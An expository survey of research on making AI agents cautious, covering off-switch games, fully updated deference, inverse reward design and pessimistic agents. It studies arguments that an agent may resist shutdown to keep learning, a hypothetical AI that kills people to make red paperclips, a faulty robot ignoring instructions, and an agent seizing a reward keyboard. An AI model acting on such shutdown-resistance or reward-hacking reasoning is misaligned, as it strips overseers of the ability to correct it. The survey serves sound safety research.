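The rounding also has odd results. In one of Barrington's cases, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger only scares her, and not pulling it does nothing. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. If he knew which kind of chamber was next, he should not pull the trigger, whichever kind it was. But a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so while he doesn't know, he should pull it to save the others. No agent that maximizes expected value would choose this way. Barrington accepts the result because Ronnie's uncertainty lifts the ban on killing while the other lives remain at stake.

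Other designs rank the agent's goals strictly, without rounding. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments where an agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward or cause a catastrophe. It proves that no single reward function can give an agent all five properties of corrigibility, meaning openness to correction, across such environments. It instead proposes separate rewards in strict order, with safety ahead of the task. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) likewise rank a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task. A strict ranking suits a clear instruction, but for acts that are only possibly forbidden it brings back the problem of tiny probabilities, because the agent will give up any amount of task reward for the slightest reduction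 in risk.

Absolute constraints produce caution by replacing the decision rule. They must also cover the right acts. Barrington grants that an AI will look for loopholes, so designers must state its duties precisely, and they again face the original problem of listing prohibitions.

### A catastrophe the agent knows about

An agent that maximizes expected value can be cautious about a danger it fully understands. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studies an agent whose state is a single number, such as a bank balance. If the number falls to zero, the agent receives a penalty and the game ends. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the number by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which may raise or lower it. Its reward is the change in the number.

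In one example, the safe action always gains 1. The risky action gains 24 with probability 0.65 and loses 30 otherwise, an average gain of 5.1. If the agent considers only the next step, the risky action is better at every position. But the best long-term plan is to take the safe action in the 30 positions nearest zero, where a single loss would end the game, and the risky action everywhere else. Near zero, the agent accepts a smaller average gain now because ending the game would forfeit later gains.

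The opposite happens when every action loses on average. In another example, the safe action always loses 16, while the risky one gains 30 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The best plan is now to gamble in the 16 positions nearest zero, even though the penalty for reaching zero is 100,000 points. From those positions the safe action would certainly reach zero, while a win would at least postpone it. Chen ran 495 versions of the game, 69 of them declining like this one, and in all 69 the agent gambled when it was closest to zero. A simple learning agent that was not told the rules found much the same strategies by trial and error.

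Chen's model has only two actions and one known danger, but the reason its agent gambles applies more generally. A large penalty makes an agent careful only if it can avoid the penalty, which is the third of the four premises. A delivery robot with a nearly flat battery may try the playground for the same reason if it expects to stall in traffic on the familiar route. Raising the penalty for stalling would make it more willing to do so.

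### When the agent can learn more

The robot's uncertainty matters much more if it can ask a dispatcher about the route. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the route is forbidden and the penalty is 100. Without asking, the robot takes the route and expects 11 points. If it asks a dispatcher who always knows the answer, it earns 12 points 99% of the time and takes the familiar route for 10 points 1% of the time, an average of 11.98. Asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 0.98 points. The benefit is greatest, at 1.96 points, when the chance is 2% and both routes have the same expected value.

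The robot has a reason to ask about unknown ground even if it is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose the robot expects to gain or lose 100 points with equal probability, on top of the usual 12. If it takes the unknown route without asking, it still averages 12 points, more than the 10 from the familiar route, so the uncertainty gives it no reason to avoid the unknown route. If it asks first, it averages 61, because it takes the unknown route for 112 points if the answer is good and the familiar route for 10 if it isn't.

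Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to an off switch. In their game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for a person to decide, or switch itself off. Acting is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only when U is positive. The expected value of waiting is therefore the average of U with its negative values replaced by zero, which is never less than the expected value of acting or switching off. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, waiting is strictly better. This gives the robot an incentive to keep its off switch working, because the person presses it only when acting would be no better than switching off.

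The result weakens if the person makes mistakes. In the delivery example, a dispatcher who gives the wrong answer more than about 33% of the time is not worth asking. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a person who is even slightly unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want instead of relying on a single best guess.

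Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but lowers the value the robot can produce, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The code works on only one version of an operating system, either the old or the new. Only the user knows which version is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. The payoffs are as follows.

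| Installed version | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, the user should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when it has new-style code. So under the best plan, the assistant acts without asking a perfectly rational user half the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that observes everything the user observes never needs to defer. Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

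Time matters as well. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that will eventually be told its true reward. If it has a fixed chance c of being told at each step, its best plan until then is to maximize

R′(s) = (1 − c) R̄(s) + c E[V*(s)]

where R̄(s) is the average reward in situation s, and E[V*(s)] is how well the agent could expect to do from there once it knew the true reward. This second term gives it a reason to avoid irreversible steps. If a shortcut would mean cutting down a hedge, for instance, the robot might leave the hedge standing until it learns whether the owner wants it. But the term shrinks as c does, and an agent that expects never to be told can do no better than maximize the average reward. Turner and colleagues add a warning that an agent keen to keep its options open may also stop people from correcting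 it.

### Fully updated deference

The most important objection to relying on uncertainty for deference is that the uncertainty may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noticed that a robot with other sources of information about its reward may do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Researchers at MIRI developed this point into what they call the problem of fully updated deference, which rests on five premises.

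1. The agent accepts shutdown only because people know something about its true reward that it doesn't.
2. It can learn the same thing while it keeps running, by watching people or questioning them.
3. Once nothing more is worth learning, its remaining doubts average out, and it pursues the average reward as if it were certain.
4. It expects to achieve more of that reward than people would if they switched it off.
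5. It can foresee all this now.

The agent should therefore resist shutdown, learn what it can, and then act. Suppose it considers two possible rewards equally likely, and any plan that serves one is useless for the other. If it guesses, it expects half the achievable value. If it thinks people would achieve 70% of that value after switching it off, it expects more from shutdown than from guessing. But it expects nearly 100% if it stays on and learns which reward is right before acting, so it does better by resisting shutdown.

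Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The humans tell it that if it lets them switch it off, they will fill the universe with good things that are probably the right color. The AI asks what their favorite color is, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

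Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, objected to the argument in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He said that the paperclip AI must have started out certain that people want paperclips in some color, and that no sensible designer would give it such a belief. In his view, an agent that started with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission, and would have reason to ask even about staying on to observe if that might do harm. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the agent's average over possible goals far from what people value.

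Supporters of reward uncertainty can extend Russell's point. Suppose the agent gives the true reward a reasonable probability from the start and reasons well about the evidence. If it then concludes that shutdown would be worse for people, it is probably right, and resisting would serve them. On this view, fully updated deference is not a separate problem. The remaining problems are that the agent's starting beliefs may exclude the truth, and that its beliefs are hard to keep accurate when developers mostly select for effective action.

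This reply is right about where the error would have to come from, but it removes much of the appeal of deference. People want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake in how the agent learns their values. Uncertainty doesn't protect them from that mistake if it keeps the agent safe only when the learning would reach the right answer anyway. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point, that deference depends on how well calibrated the agent is and what other sources of information it has.

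The objection is weaker for agents that still have a lot to learn. They still have questions worth asking, and they don't need a perfect account of human values to know that people don't want to be killed. How long the objection stays weak depends on how quickly agents learn and whether they learn the right thing. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn people's actual preferences.

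### When the true reward is missing

An agent that gives the true reward a probability of zero will never come to believe in it, however much evidence it sees. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a small programming error can cause this. A robot chooses between an action worth 1 and one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A person knows θ, but the robot does not. If θ is 1, the second action loses 50 points, so the robot ought to listen to the person. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot believes the second action is worth 2 + 52θ. This value is at least 2 whatever θ is, so the robot takes the second action regardless of what the person says.

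The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as its designers intended, but not about the sign, where the mistake is. In half of the faulty cases θ is 1 and the robot loses 50 points, which lowers the average across all cases by 2.5 points. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2 points, so no instructions from the person can make the expected value positive.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to obey. The person can now choose instructions that earn 1 point when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty robot can avoid situations in which the shutdown command is available, because it will do so.

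Testing the agent's beliefs before trusting it may not reveal the error. One proposal is to have a robot follow instructions for a while and let it act independently only if its model predicts those instructions accurately. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It watches a person choose the good action many times, predicts each choice perfectly, and passes the test, but then takes the bad action every time.

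Russell argues that a small error in the agent's reward need not matter. If maximizing a slightly wrong reward gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they will still be far better off than without the agent's help. But this measures the error by the result of maximizing, which designers can't observe in advance. They can check how often the reward agrees with their own judgment on a sample of situations, but 99.9% agreement is much weaker evidence that maximizing the reward will turn out well. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that searches widely is likely to find its highest score among the remaining 0.1%.

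## Risk-averse planning with an inferred reward

Inverse reward design treats the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. Alice had only seen her robot drive on grass and dirt, so the reward she wrote is good evidence of how she wants it to behave there, but no evidence of how she wants it to behave on lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for how likely each possible reward is to be the true one, given the one Alice wrote. They then had the robot plan cautiously wherever the likely rewards differ.

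### From the written reward to the true one

The method describes a route by its feature counts, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and collects these counts in a list φ. A reward is a list of weights, w, with one weight for each feature. The route's total reward is w·φ, the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice pictures how the robot would drive in the training environment under each reward she might write. The better that driving is by her true weights w, the more likely she is to write the reward. The probability that she writes proxy weights w̃ is

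P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(k w·φ̃)

where φ̃ holds the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in training, and k measures Alice's skill. If k is 0, she chooses at random. If it is very large, she always writes one of the best rewards available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(k w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability the robot assigns to w. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice might have written, which stops the robot from favoring weights merely because they give every route a high total.

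Suppose the training ground has a dirt path and a shortcut across grass. If Alice minds the grass, the path is worth 8 to her and the shortcut 5. If she doesn't mind, the path is still worth 8 but the shortcut is worth 10. She writes a reward that sends the robot down the path. With k = 1, she would write such a reward 95% of the time if she minds the grass and 12% of the time if she doesn't. A robot that started with even odds is now 89% sure that she minds.

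The same calculation does not change the robot's beliefs about the weight on lava, whatever weight Alice's own reward gives it. Neither route crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the weight on lava drops out.

Computing Z(w) is the hard part, because finding the feature counts for a reward means planning a route with it, and Alice could have written infinitely many rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of rewards plus the candidate w. The other sums over routes instead, which amounts to pretending that Alice drove the robot k times herself and inferring her reward from those drives. Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning.

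### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and lava in which a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often each robot entered a lava cell under four conditions.

In the first two conditions, the robot had direct readings of the terrain. One tested for side effects, with a separate reading for lava that was never switched on in training. The other tested for reward hacking, using two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot whose reward relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava.

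In the other two conditions, nothing identified lava. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and Alice forgot that lava might exist. She wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the first of these conditions, she fitted a reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of those three terrains. In the second, a classifier first labeled each cell as one of the three, and she based her reward on the labels.

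The baseline robot maximized Alice's reward exactly as she wrote it. The others used inverse reward design with one of two approximations of Z(w), then planned risk-aversely. With direct readings, these robots avoided lava in the side-effects condition and went to the deceptive cells less often than the baseline in the reward-hacking condition. Results with the raw numbers were similar, even though the robots had no reading for lava. This suggests that an agent doesn't always need a ready-made concept of a forbidden thing to avoid it. It may be enough that the thing looks different from everything in training.

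Every robot did much worse with the classifier, which often labeled at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design was also harder with the classifier, because it required finding weights on the raw numbers that explained routes planned from the labels, and estimating the uncertainty in those weights.

Even with raw observations, the method works only if some reward the robot considers is close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no simple weighting of the three colors would match what Alice wants.

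### When the designer misunderstands the environment

The formula also assumes that Alice knows how the robot will behave in training. Mechergui and Sreedharan (*Expectation Alignment*, 2024) consider a user who is wrong about this. A robot can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the user has mixed up which is which. Any reward she expects to work will send the robot to the unsafe state, so no reward both works and looks right to her. They conclude that there may be no single true reward to infer, and propose inferring which states the user expects the robot to reach or avoid.

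The example depends on how Mechergui and Sreedharan set up the problem. The robot can do nothing after pressing a switch, so only the switches can carry a reward. A reward for being in the safe state would have worked whatever the user believed about the switches. But people often reward actions for the results they expect, and then the same problem can arise. Mechergui and Sreedharan also point out that a user may fail to mention a bad state, such as being on top of a table, because she thinks the robot can't reach it. Her omission will then mislead an inference that assumes she understood the robot.

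### Which part does the avoiding

Inference alone gives the robot no reason to avoid lava. In an Alignment Forum comment on Cohen and Hutter's paper, the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that inverse reward design only makes the robot uncertain about a lava cell, whose expected reward is still 0. On Alice's scale, dirt is worth 0.1 and grass −0.2, so a robot that maximized expected reward would cross lava to avoid grass.

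Lavaland doesn't measure how much inference and risk-averse planning each contribute, because every robot that inferred the reward also planned cautiously. A later paper, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), separates the two in a small grid where an agent knew the reward of every tile but one. The agent saw a single expert demonstration, which was consistent with the unknown tile being either good or bad. It then started next to that tile and could reach the goal by crossing it or going around.

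When the agent planned for the average reward, it valued the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it took the shortcut. When Bajgar and colleagues had it plan for the average minus two standard deviations, with the same beliefs, the shortcut's value fell to 2.7 and the agent took the detour. If the shortcut's value falls linearly as the penalty grows, the agent would have switched routes at a penalty of about 1.1 standard deviations, so with a penalty of one standard deviation it would still have taken the shortcut.

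They also measured the effect of risk aversion over 100 random grids, where the expert's demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. The risk-averse rule maximized the average return over the worst tenth of plausible rewards. ValueWalk is a slow method that samples from the correct probabilities, and QVIRL is their faster approximation. AVRIL is an earlier, overconfident method whose 90% ranges contained the true reward only 52% of the time. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible under the true reward.

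| Source of beliefs | True return, average rule | True return, risk-averse rule | Worst-tenth return, average rule | Worst-tenth return, risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

Risk aversion made little difference when beliefs were accurate. It greatly helped AVRIL, whose beliefs were bad, though AVRIL still did far worse than the others. So a cautious rule may partly make up for bad beliefs, at least when the alternative is worse than acting at random. The policy that was best under the true reward scored only −4.1 in the worst tenth, because it was not designed to avoid uncertain cells. Avoiding them would have meant giving up some of the reward that policy earned.

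### Worst cases need a reference point

For Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a worst-case rule. The planner draws a set of possible reward weights from the robot's beliefs and finds each route's lowest total reward under those weights. It then picks the route for which this lowest total is highest. The planner can use the worst weights for the route as a whole or for each step separately.

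Suppose the robot has drawn two sets of reward weights. In one, lava is worth −10 and ice is worth 10, and in the other the values are swapped. A route that crosses one cell of each totals 0 under both sets, so its worst case is 0 if the planner scores the whole route with one set at a time. If the planner instead takes the worst case at each step, the total is −20, because it uses the first set for lava and the second for ice.

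The step-by-step version was substantially more robust than the whole-route version in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they drew only a limited sample of weights. If there are four unfamiliar terrains, and each draw has an even chance of marking each one as bad, ten draws will almost certainly mark every terrain as bad at least once. But the whole-route version is fully cautious only if a single draw marks all four as bad, and the chance that at least one of the ten draws does so is only 48%.

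The worst-case rule also depends on which outcome the planner counts as zero, while maximizing the average does not. Suppose the delivery robot considers two possible rewards. Under one, the unfamiliar route is 2 points better than the familiar one, and under the other it is 50 points worse. If the familiar route counts as zero, the worst case for the unfamiliar route is −50, so the robot stays on the familiar one. If the unfamiliar route counts as zero, the worst case for the familiar route is −2, so the robot takes the unfamiliar one across the playground. The robot chooses the route that counts as zero unless the other is better under every reward it considers.

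The choice of zero point therefore determines what the robot does when in doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three choices. Setting the reward of the starting position to zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. Setting the reward of the average feature counts from training to zero makes it try to drive as it did in training. The third choice compares each route with the others available under the same reward. Using training behavior as the zero point worked best, which they attribute to the test maps being similar enough to the training maps that the robot could usually still drive as it had before. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case. If an agent's environment is quite unlike its training, the designer would need some other safe default and may not know one.

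### Subtracting the variance

A planner can also take the average reward and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested this on an agent that keeps learning what its designer wants. The agent crosses 12-by-12 grids and asks a simulated person which of several rewards produces the best behavior in each grid. Liampas compared four cautious planners. Two subtracted the variance of the reward, multiplied by 1 or by 100, and two used the worst case at each step from 10 or 100 sampled rewards.

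The planner that subtracted the variance once from the average reward worked best overall. It consistently took routes with more certain rewards than a planner that maximized the average, but its routes also earned much less while the agent was still unsure of the true reward. The shortfall disappeared at about the time the agent learned the reward, when the average-maximizing planner also became optimal. So the agent was cautious only while it was still learning the reward, which is what a designer would want if it learns the right reward. It did in these tests, because the simulated person answered from the true reward.

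Liampas also introduced new features with each batch of grids, to roughly imitate an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar things. While the agent was very uncertain, the cautious planner's routes had almost half the variance of the other planner's. The agent needed about 40 rounds of updating its beliefs to perform optimally, compared with 30 or fewer when all the features were there from the start.

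Some cautious agents made little progress on their task. On one grid, both a worst-case planner and one with the high variance penalty preferred to stay near the start. Liampas calls this tendency "blindness to success" and warns of a more serious version, in which the penalty is so high that the agent chooses a harmful act because its result is certain. Suppose the unfamiliar route has an average value of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, so its variance is 9. With a penalty coefficient of 100, the planner values the route at 12 − 100 × 9 = −888 and would choose an act with a certain value of −20 instead.

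Subtracting the variance also penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar complaint about their own planner, which would avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one. The variance penalty can even make a planner choose a route that is certain to be worse. A route worth either 12 or 24 with equal probability has an average of 18 and a variance of 36, so a planner with a coefficient of 1 values it at −18 and takes a route worth 10 instead.

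The planner's choice of route also depends on the unit of reward. If reward is counted in points, the route with an average of 12 and a variance of 9 is worth 3, less than the familiar route's 10. If reward is counted in tens of points, the same route has an average of 1.2 and a variance of 0.09, so it is worth 1.11, more than the familiar route's 1. A penalty based on the standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

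An agent can limit needless caution by being cautious only where it knows very little. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021), a robot scores its uncertainty about each terrain's weight from 0 (certain) to 1 (no information). If the score passes a threshold, which the designer has to set, the robot plans with the lowest plausible weight for that terrain. Otherwise it uses the expected weight. The robot therefore ignores small doubts about a terrain such as grass and assumes the worst case only for unfamiliar terrain.

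### The same beliefs as a bonus or a penalty

Hahami and colleagues pair their optimistic rule, which values an option at μ + σ²/(2β) for normal beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with a pessimistic one. For this they imagine an adversary who can replace the agent's beliefs p with a worse distribution Q, but has to pay for the change:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

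Here KL(Q‖p) is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and β is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence. With normal beliefs, the adversary's best choice is to lower the mean by σ²/β. The penalty term adds back half of that reduction, σ²/(2β), so the option's value is μ − σ²/(2β).

In the earlier example, the unfamiliar route has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. If β is 1, the adversary lowers the mean to 3 and incurs a penalty of 4.5, which is added back to give a pessimistic value of 7.5. The optimistic value is 16.5. The familiar route is worth a certain 10, so the pessimistic robot stays on it and the optimistic robot leaves it, although both assign the same probabilities. If β is 4, the pessimistic value rises to about 10.9 and both robots take the unfamiliar route. The pessimistic robot switches to that route when β exceeds 2.25.

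As β grows, the value under either rule approaches the average, and as β approaches zero, the pessimistic value approaches the worst reward the agent considers possible. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting behavior, though they say the two values could differ. With a single β, a designer who tightens the KL penalty also makes the model less cautious about uncertain rewards. This may be reasonable, since a model that stays close to its starting behavior has less chance to exploit errors.

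The pessimistic robot's choice at β = 4 also depends on the shape of its beliefs. When its belief has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, a 100-point loss from crossing a playground is 33 standard deviations below the mean, so the robot is effectively certain that the route doesn't cross one. If it instead expects 12 points with 99% probability and −88 with 1%, the average is 11, but the pessimistic formula gives about −70. The robot then stays on the familiar route unless β is above about 78. The optimistic formula gives 11.96, close to the 12 points the robot would expect if there were no chance of a playground.

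A pessimistic rule can therefore make an agent very cautious about a rare disaster, provided the agent believes one is possible. Hahami and colleagues point out more generally that the penalty is only as useful as the beliefs it is based on. If the robot overconfidently puts the standard deviation at 1 instead of 3, the pessimistic value at β = 1 rises from 7.5 to 11.5 and the robot takes the unfamiliar route. Other researchers have tried to estimate uncertainty better for language models by comparing several reward models.

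### A danger the agent has already met

An agent can also learn to avoid a danger by encountering it many times. In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) trained an agent to move a point across a flat surface to a target, with a circular danger zone in between. On each step inside the zone, the agent had a chance of losing 10 points, which was 10% at the center and about 0.2% at the edge. Özalp set the rewards so that an agent maximizing its average return would go straight through the zone and a risk-averse one would go around it.

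The agent learned the average and standard deviation of each action's value. When choosing an action, it subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a higher multiple, it tended to go around the circle. Özalp trained only one agent for each setting and offers the result as an illustration.

The agent took a detour like the Lavaland robot's, but for a different reason. Its reward included the penalty from the start, and it could enter the danger zone during training and learn the odds of being penalized. The Lavaland robot had never seen lava, and the reward Alice wrote didn't penalize lava. If Özalp had left the penalty out of the reward, as a designer does with a prohibition she hasn't thought of, the zone would have had no extra randomness and the agent would have gone straight through.

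Özalp argues against penalizing the other kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, because an agent should visit unfamiliar situations to learn about them. The method is mainly meant to correct the overestimates that come from choosing the highest-scoring action, and in eight of nine standard control tasks it scored higher than a variant that took the lower of two learned estimates. But these scores measure how well an agent learns when mistakes in training do no harm outside the simulation, so they are not evidence that exploring is safe where some unfamiliar situations are forbidden.

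The best amount of risk aversion also varied widely between tasks. Raising the multiple from 0 to 0.5 roughly tripled the score on a hopping task, from 1,132 to 3,364. On a task that involved landing a spacecraft in wind, the same change lowered the score from 266 to −78. Özalp could find the best setting only by trying several and comparing their scores. A designer can't use that method for a prohibition that the score leaves out.

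## Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent assumes the worst about the whole world, including what its actions will lead to and what reward will follow, while the cautious planners in Lavaland assumed the worst only about the reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. Of the results so far, this comes closest to a proof that unknown prohibitions can make an agent careful. But the agent needs unlimited computation and a safe mentor, and it may have to be too pessimistic to be of much use.

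### How the agent chooses

A world model takes everything that has happened so far, plus the agent's next action, and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent starts with a list of world models, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. At each step it selects models from most to least probable, stopping once their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. It then calculates each policy's expected reward under every selected model, and follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

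Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the delivery robot's familiar route is certain to be worth 0.5. The robot gives 97% probability to a world where the unfamiliar route is worth 0.6, and 3% to a world where that route crosses a playground and all reward stops. The unfamiliar route is worth 0.58 on average, so a robot that maximized expected value would take it. A pessimistic robot with β at 0.95 would take it too, because the first world alone covers more than 95% of its belief. With β at 0.98, the robot has to consider both worlds, so the worst case for the unfamiliar route is 0 and it stays on the familiar one.

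If β were 1, the agent would keep every model. For any action, at least one of these would be a model in which that action ends all reward, so every worst case would be 0. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier evidence that extreme pessimism works badly. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed an agent that maximizes its worst possible return, and in 2003 Chris Gaskett found in experiments that this kind of pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, under which the agent values an action as if, at each later step, it had some chance of taking the worst action instead of the best.

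The worst-case planners in Lavaland also needed a reference outcome to count as zero. Cohen and Hutter instead fix the scale so that zero is the lowest reward any model can predict, and the designers make sure the rewards they actually give are always slightly higher.

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent also has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2 and the mentor's value is higher by 0.2, the agent defers one time in ten. It always defers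 when every policy has a worst case of 0.

### Why it avoids unprecedented events

Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as the robot driving across a playground. Let μ be the true model of the world, and let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's list contains every world model up to some limit of complexity, so if E is simple enough for a program within that limit to recognize, μ_E is already on the list without anyone telling the agent about E.

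Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If μ_E starts with a thousandth of μ's probability, that ratio will be the same after a million ordinary deliveries. Cohen and Hutter call it c_E.

While the agent keeps μ_E, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a better worst case if one exists, and otherwise defers to the mentor. Either way, it does not cause E itself.

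The argument fails only if the agent discards μ_E. The discarded models have a total probability below 1 − β, so the agent keeps μ_E as long as its probability is at least 1 − β. That probability is always c_E times the probability of the true model, μ, so it gets too low only if misleading evidence makes μ look very improbable. This is unlikely, because by Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that μ's probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.

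Combining these steps, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true model.

Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, is at most 1%. At that point μ_E has a probability of one ten-millionth. For 99% assurance, a designer must therefore set 1 − β to at most one ten-millionth, so β must be at least 0.9999999.

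This caution persists as the agent learns, unlike deference in the argument about fully updated deference. The pessimistic agent eventually stops asking for help, but it still avoids E, because it could discover that μ_E is wrong only if E happened.

### Whether such an agent would be useful

A designer can lower β somewhat by having the mentor choose all the actions at first. Cohen and Hutter suggest treating the agent's beliefs after this period as its new prior. If the true model's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, then 1 − β can be fifty times larger. But c_E stays the same until E happens, so even if the agent were almost certain of the true model, 1 − β could be at most about one in 100,000.

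Events that are harder to describe have a smaller c_E and need a higher β. "The robot crosses a playground" is short in English, but c_E depends on the length of a program that can recognize a playground from the robot's sensor readings.

Cohen and Hutter expect that an agent with β at 0.99 would act on any pattern it was more than 99% sure was real. They tentatively suggest that people often miss such patterns, so the agent could outperform them. But at 0.9999999, it could rely only on patterns it was almost certain were real. In an Alignment Forum post about the work, Cohen says that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act. He does not know whether the agent would be useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah commented on the post that such an agent might defer to the mentor every time.

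Less pessimism might be enough to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. Cohen imagines an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard in Oxford. The agent has one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another in which it depends on which keys are pressed. Both fit the evidence so far. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would not seize it, because under the first, making the operators unhappy would lower its reward. Cohen expects this to work at a much lower β than the theorem requires to avoid a disaster, but he offers it only as an intuition. In the paper, he and Hutter recommend demanding more rigor from reassuring arguments like this one than from worrying ones.

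### Matching and surpassing the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They do not show how long either takes.

The first result is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent with the mentor starting from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has made an irreversible mistake can still count as successful by this standard, since nobody could do better from there. For example, a robot at the bottom of a canal does as well as a dispatcher would after taking over its controls at that point. Only the safety theorem gives any assurance that the robot will stay out of the canal.

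Cohen and Hutter use a coin-flipping example to show that the agent does more than copy its mentor. At each step, the agent or the mentor chooses heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it averages 0.75. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer trying to decide whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure that they don't come from the fair one.

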